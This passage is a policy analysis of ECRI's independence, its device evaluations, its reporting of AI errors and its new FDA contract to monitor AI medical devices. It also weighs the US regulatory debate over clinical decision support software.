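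ECRI's *Conflict of Interest* describes rules in force since 1971. ECRI accepts no grants, gifts, finder's fees or consulting projects from device or drug companies, and no advertising from anyone. Employees may not own shares in those companies, and ECRI checks employees' federal tax returns for them. This is unusually intrusive, though a return would not necessarily reveal unsold shares that paid no dividend. ECRI's *Independent Device Evaluation* adds that the policy covers emotional and intellectual bias, which is much harder to detect.

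ECRI's published rules do not mention selling information to manufacturers. Its *Manufacturers* says that ECRI is "not a contract testing lab" but encourages companies to review its research, market data and device assessments. ECRI's sales staff for manufacturers may be selling this material. Such sales would not break the ban on consulting, but ECRI might not want to offend manufacturers that are its customers.

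The rules also refer only to device and drug companies, but much hospital AI comes from vendors of electronic record systems and other software companies, some of whose products are not legally devices. ECRI could make its policy more convincing for AI by stating whether it covers those companies too.

### What members, and everyone else, can see

Only members of certain ECRI programs can read the evaluations, so outside researchers who might want to check the method cannot see the ratings. ECRI says that about half of American and Canadian hospitals use the evaluations to help choose devices. Access is restricted partly because membership fees replace the money that ECRI, to stay independent, refuses to take from manufacturers. ECRI says that it immediately vets and publishes any hazard it discovers during an evaluation.

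Public funding can also pay for device evaluations. NICE, the public body that advises England's health service on treatments and technology, has published a free assessment of ten AI products for colonoscopy. NICE's *Information about the technologies* shows that all ten help detect polyps and four also help characterize them, and it directs readers to their costs. An American hospital without ECRI membership could start with NICE's assessment, after checking which products and versions are available in the United States.

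ECRI restricts what suppliers can say about its findings. They may tell customers that ECRI has evaluated a product, give the evaluation's title and date, and link to it. They may not quote selectively or imply that ECRI endorses the product, and they need written permission to use its findings in advertising. These rules prevent a company from advertising praise for its software's speed while omitting criticism of its accuracy. However, the supplier of a one-star product can still truthfully say that ECRI evaluated it, and a non-member following the link could not see the rating. Hospitals should therefore not treat the existence of an evaluation as a recommendation.

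ECRI does not test products against the standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and it offers no certification or product labels. Even when ECRI rates a device highly, a buyer still needs the manufacturer's evidence that it meets the relevant standards. A device that meets them all can still be awkward to use, and a comparative evaluation is better suited to revealing that.

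### When the software changes after the test

A laboratory test covers the software version ECRI had at the time. Elugunti and Rodriguez-Campos warn in their slides that a model's performance could vary after an update, and change control plans make updates easier.

A model update may leave a device's screen layout, alert style and override procedure unchanged, so ECRI's findings on these should last longer than its other findings. Accuracy and how a product compares with its rivals can change much sooner. Suppose ECRI gives one stroke-detection tool four stars in January and another three, because the second misses more small strokes. If the second tool's manufacturer fixes this in June, a hospital that relies on the January ratings in September could buy the worse product.

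Before buying, a hospital should ask which version ECRI tested and what has changed since. It can also keep a set of its own scans with confirmed diagnoses and run them through the software after each major update. Because the scans stay the same, a change in the results would indicate a change in the software rather than in the patients. This test complements the hospital's baseline measurement, which shows whether the tool improves care. Elugunti and Rodriguez-Campos also suggest asking whether the device has monitoring tools that raise an alarm when they detect a problem.

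ECRI could help by retesting products after major updates. It already offers on-demand evaluations that it says take "days, not months". *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) reports that ECRI will also test selected AI devices in its laboratory under its FDA contract.

### Is ECRI the only independent tester?

ECRI often says that its testing is unique, but the scope of the claim varies. In *How To*, a webcast on hands-on testing, ECRI describes its laboratory as the only one of its kind in North America. Elsewhere it says the laboratory is the only one in the world, and in August 2026 it called itself the only organization worldwide that independently evaluates medical devices.

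The broadest version of the claim is wrong, at least for AI. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* describes an independent comparison of commercial products, seven for finding lung nodules and two for estimating children's bone age from X-rays. The researchers ran both bone-age products on the same 326 hand X-rays and compared the results with those of three expert radiologists.

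That study covered only two uses of AI, whereas ECRI says it has evaluated 69 categories of device. ECRI may well be the only private organization in North America with a permanent laboratory that tests such a wide range of hospital equipment, but the evidence for this is its own claim. Even members should look for outside comparisons before buying imaging software, so they can check ECRI's rating against a published study.

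## From calls for oversight to monitoring AI devices for the FDA

ECRI wants regulators to do more of the checking that it asks of hospitals. In a 2024 interview with MedTech Dive, Schabacker called the FDA's approach to clinical decision support "much too laissez faire". He was responding to the agency's 2022 guidance and said that some suppliers avoid regulation by presenting their products as decision support. A tool that reduces dozens of measurements to a few could help doctors, but Schabacker feared that less experienced doctors would treat its suggestions as decisions.

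Schabacker wanted the FDA to demand more evidence from companies before they sell a device, or at least to set up postmarket surveillance, which tracks how a device performs and what harm it does after it goes on sale. Surveillance is a poor substitute for evidence before sale because it detects a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. But no premarket test can cover every hospital or every later change, so there is a good case for both.

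Schabacker held up Britain as a better example but overstated what it required. As he understood it, AI tools there had to prove safe and effective in a "virtual sandbox", a simulation of clinical use, before approval. The British regulator's sandbox, the AI Airlock, began in 2024 as a pilot for a handful of products, and other AI devices could reach the market without it.

### Does the FDA have enough power?

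The device industry saw less need for change. In May 2024 AdvaMed, the manufacturers' trade association, told Congress that the FDA's authority was "flexible and robust enough" for AI, MedTech Dive reports.

That may be true of the FDA's power over which devices go on sale, but it has less power to monitor them afterwards. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency order a manufacturer to collect and analyze data on a device already in use. According to the Paragon Health Institute (2025), a health policy think tank, the FDA has said that this authority is limited and that the agency lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said the agency cannot oversee AI after sale without help from the private sector.

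The FDA also collects reports of adverse events. Cohen (2025) examined the agency's main database of these reports for about 950 AI devices and found the system insufficient for judging whether the devices are safe and effective.

In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and correct changes over time. In its December 1 reply, the American Hospital Association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices, fit any new requirements into existing rules, and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7.

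Concentrating on higher-risk devices makes sense if risk means how badly a failure could hurt a patient, which the FDA can judge in advance. Paragon's narrower proposal is to scrutinize devices that have already raised objective concerns about the consistency of their output. This would cost less, but somebody has to notice the inconsistency first, and performance drift is easy to miss.

### What ECRI asked the government to do

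ECRI answered the FDA's request too. It has made several submissions on AI, most of which ECRI lists on its AI hub:

| Date | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | White House science office | Practical recommendations for the national AI Action Plan |
| July 2025 | National Institutes of Health | Generative AI tools that use the institutes' controlled data |
| December 2025 | FDA | Measuring how AI devices perform in real use |
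| February 2026 | Department of Health and Human Services | Speeding up the use of AI in clinical care |
| February 2026 | Department of Health and Human Services | Patient safety under HTI-5, a proposal to cut certification requirements for health software |
| April 2026 | House health subcommittee | Oversight of digital health devices and decision support |

The April 2026 statement made four requests, which Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency for Digital Health*, sets out. ECRI wanted:

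- a public classification that distinguishes validated medical devices from wellness products
- oversight that covers the risk of inaccurate readings as well as physical and electrical hazards
- enforceable transparency for all decision support used in direct clinical care
- mandatory proof that devices are accurate across different groups of patients

The first two concern gadgets such as wearables that estimate blood pressure or glucose. Many of these have no FDA oversight, and no one is required to report their failures. The third returns to Schabacker's 2024 complaint. ECRI objected that the FDA's guidance on decision support had no enforceable transparency requirements, and that exemptions Congress was then considering could reduce oversight further.

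ECRI argued that clinicians who cannot see a tool's algorithm or training data may rely on it too heavily. Disclosing these would help a hospital judge whether the tool suits its patients, but few doctors could predict a model's mistakes from its code. Doctors would benefit more from proof that the tool is accurate across patient groups.

The government has instead mostly moved toward less oversight of decision support. The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, aimed mainly at faster adoption and less regulation, although it recommended regulatory sandboxes. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 relaxed enforcement for some software that gives a single recommendation.

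### The end of the federal AI label

HTI-5 removed a rule much like the one ECRI wanted. Hospitals need certified records software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about that tool. These disclosures resembled the nutrition label that Schabacker wants, and included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

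ONC's original proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria along with the AI label. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removed only 14, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back. ECRI and the other critics may have helped to save some of the criteria, but the requirements for an AI label and for risk management still end on December 28, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the label.

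ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The first reason is plausible but largely irrelevant, because the people most likely to use the labels are those who choose and oversee a hospital's software.

The third reason is weaker. Much of the decision support inside records systems is exempt from FDA device regulation, so only the nondiscrimination rule applies to those tools. A risk score that was equally inaccurate for everyone would presumably comply with that rule.

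Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 facts in their purchase contracts and again at every model update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have to accept whatever its records vendor offers.

### Reporting AI errors to ECRI

On August 25, 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential channel that dates from 1972, to cover AI explicitly. ECRI wants reports of any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced a risk, including malfunctions, incorrect output and unsafe behavior. The tool can be clinical or operational, and the error need not have reached a patient. For example, ECRI would want a report if software that drafts clinical notes added an allergy the patient never mentioned, even if the doctor deleted it.

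ECRI's clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI informs manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators through a hazard report, which describes the problem and recommends ways to reduce the risk. ECRI cannot order a recall or repair. ECRI also encourages hospitals to keep using other reporting channels, such as Patient Safety Organizations and legally required state or federal reporting.

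Schabacker said at HLTH that the first AI reports had begun to arrive by November 2026. Even a few reports could be valuable, because two hospitals that each see one strange result may both dismiss it, but an investigator who receives both reports can look for a shared cause.

### What a survey of 124 people can show

ECRI published a survey with the announcement. Its 124 respondents were mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The AI tools respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes (37%), followed by decision support in health records and clinical chatbots (31% each).

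None of these figures is an error rate. To calculate one, ECRI would need to know how many outputs the tools produced and how many were wrong. A respondent who saw one bad note among 10,000 counts the same as one who saw 500. The 9% also combines errors that affected a decision with errors that merely reached a patient, and doesn't show how many patients were harmed.

The 9% is also not a reliable estimate of how many hospitals have had such an error. Even in a random sample of 124, a result of 11 would be compatible with a true share of about 5% to 15%. People who had seen an AI error may also have been more likely to respond. The 7% in ECRI's earlier webcast poll on possible AI incidents has similar problems. The two polls asked different questions, so the rise to 9% is not evidence that errors are becoming more common.

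The most useful result is that 35% of respondents were unsure whether they had encountered a bad AI output in the past year, even though most respondents had jobs that involve finding out what goes wrong in hospitals.

### Why AI errors are hard to recognize

Schabacker gave two reasons in 2024: it is often difficult to tell whether the AI, the clinician or the rest of the device caused an adverse event, and staff may not know that the device contains AI. ECRI's guide to reporting AI problems therefore covers how to find out.

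If an AI tool fails to flag a small bleed on a brain scan and the radiologist misses it too, the hospital will probably record a missed diagnosis by the radiologist. Nobody would see the AI's part unless they checked what the tool had reported and whether the lack of an alert had reassured the radiologist. An error in an AI-drafted clinical note can be just as hard to trace, because once a doctor signs the note, the mistake looks like the doctor's own.

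Hospitals could make AI errors easier to investigate by keeping the AI's original output, the software version, and a record of what the clinician changed. Without these, an investigator may be unable to reproduce an error, especially if the supplier has since updated the model.

Better records would not solve the problem of errors that nobody suspects. Voluntary reports depend on someone noticing an error, so they can reveal a new type of failure but not how often it happens. Measuring that requires tracking the tool's performance on all the patients it assesses, or on a representative sample.

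### The FDA contract

The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health has now hired ECRI to help monitor AI medical devices. Schabacker mentioned the contract at HLTH on November 18, 2026, and ECRI (2026) announced it on December 3.

According to 康, the project has four main parts:

- **A Clinical AI Advisory Group:** ECRI will recruit hospitals from across the United States.
- **Hospital data:** these hospitals will provide 12 months of data on how AI devices perform in use.
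- **Laboratory tests:** ECRI will test selected devices itself.
- **A public website:** dashboards will help regulators, manufacturers and hospitals spot faults and possible bias early.

Yesil (2026) adds in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will publish independent evaluation reports and that hospital recruitment will run through March 2027. If the 12 months of data collection start only when recruitment ends, full results are unlikely before spring 2028. They could come sooner if the first hospitals start early or supply existing data.

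ECRI and the FDA do not appear to have published the contract's value. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker gave no value, timetable or hospital names at HLTH. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the FDA is paying another company, Cognita Imaging, $1.29 million to develop a way of using language models to evaluate AI-written radiology reports. That is a different kind of project, so its price is a weak guide to the value of ECRI's contract.

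Yesil describes the contract's goal as a nationwide system that monitors AI in real time, whereas Schabacker spoke of developing a framework with hospitals' help. Schabacker's more modest description seems more likely to fit the first year or two, because ECRI is still looking for hospitals and the FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices.

### What the data could reveal

Pooling hospitals' results measures a tool's accuracy more precisely, but a failure at a single site could go unnoticed in the combined figure. Suppose a stroke-detection tool catches 90% of strokes at 20 hospitals that each treat 100 stroke patients a year. If that rate fell to 80% at one hospital, the combined figure would drop by only half a percentage point.

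That hospital's own results might not reveal the problem quickly either. In a quarter with 25 stroke patients, it would expect about five misses instead of the usual two or three. But even if nothing had changed, five or more would happen by chance in about one quarter in ten. ECRI will therefore need to track each site over time and report how uncertain its results are, or the dashboard will miss real drift and raise false alarms.

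Someone also has to confirm which patients had strokes. This takes staff time, which the American Hospital Association had warned was a problem. If hospitals must cover the cost themselves, those that volunteer will probably be large, well-equipped health systems. Their results might not apply well to small and rural hospitals, which are already less likely to test their AI.

The contract covers AI-enabled medical devices, so it will probably leave out decision support software that the FDA does not regulate as a device. Schabacker was most worried about this software in 2024, and suppliers of some of it will soon be exempt from the federal label requirement too. Even for regulated devices, the project creates no new enforcement powers. The FDA would still have to decide what to do about a device that performed badly.

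### Working for the agency it criticizes

ECRI may find it hard to judge the FDA freely while working for it, because an organization that hopes to renew a contract has a reason to soften its criticism. The risk is greater with this contract because a finding that many cleared devices perform poorly in hospitals would also reflect badly on the FDA, which cleared them. ECRI's published conflict-of-interest rules concern device and drug companies and do not address this kind of pressure.

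These risks are inferences from ECRI's incentives, and there is no evidence that the FDA has influenced its findings. ECRI has worked for the government before. Its subsidiary ISMP also has an FDA contract to help the agency detect and prevent medication errors, according to MyChesCo's *ISMP Awarded FDA Contract to Strengthen Medication Safety Surveillance*. ECRI also publicly criticized the government in 2026, when it objected to an FDA advisory committee's recommendation to let pharmacies use more peptides in custom-made drugs and warned that a White House order reducing the vaccines recommended for all children threatened public health. But it made both statements before announcing the AI contract, and neither concerned medical devices.

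A contract the size of Cognita's would bring in less than 2% of ECRI's annual revenue. But the project could also give ECRI data that no competitor has and an official role that would help it sell advice to hospitals, and ECRI might worry more about losing these than about losing the fee.

The contract's terms could settle much of this. ECRI and the FDA should publish who chooses the devices, whether the agency or manufacturers can delay or edit the results, and whether the dashboard will name products that do badly. It would be much easier to believe that ECRI is independent if it could publish a poor result for a named device without the FDA's permission.
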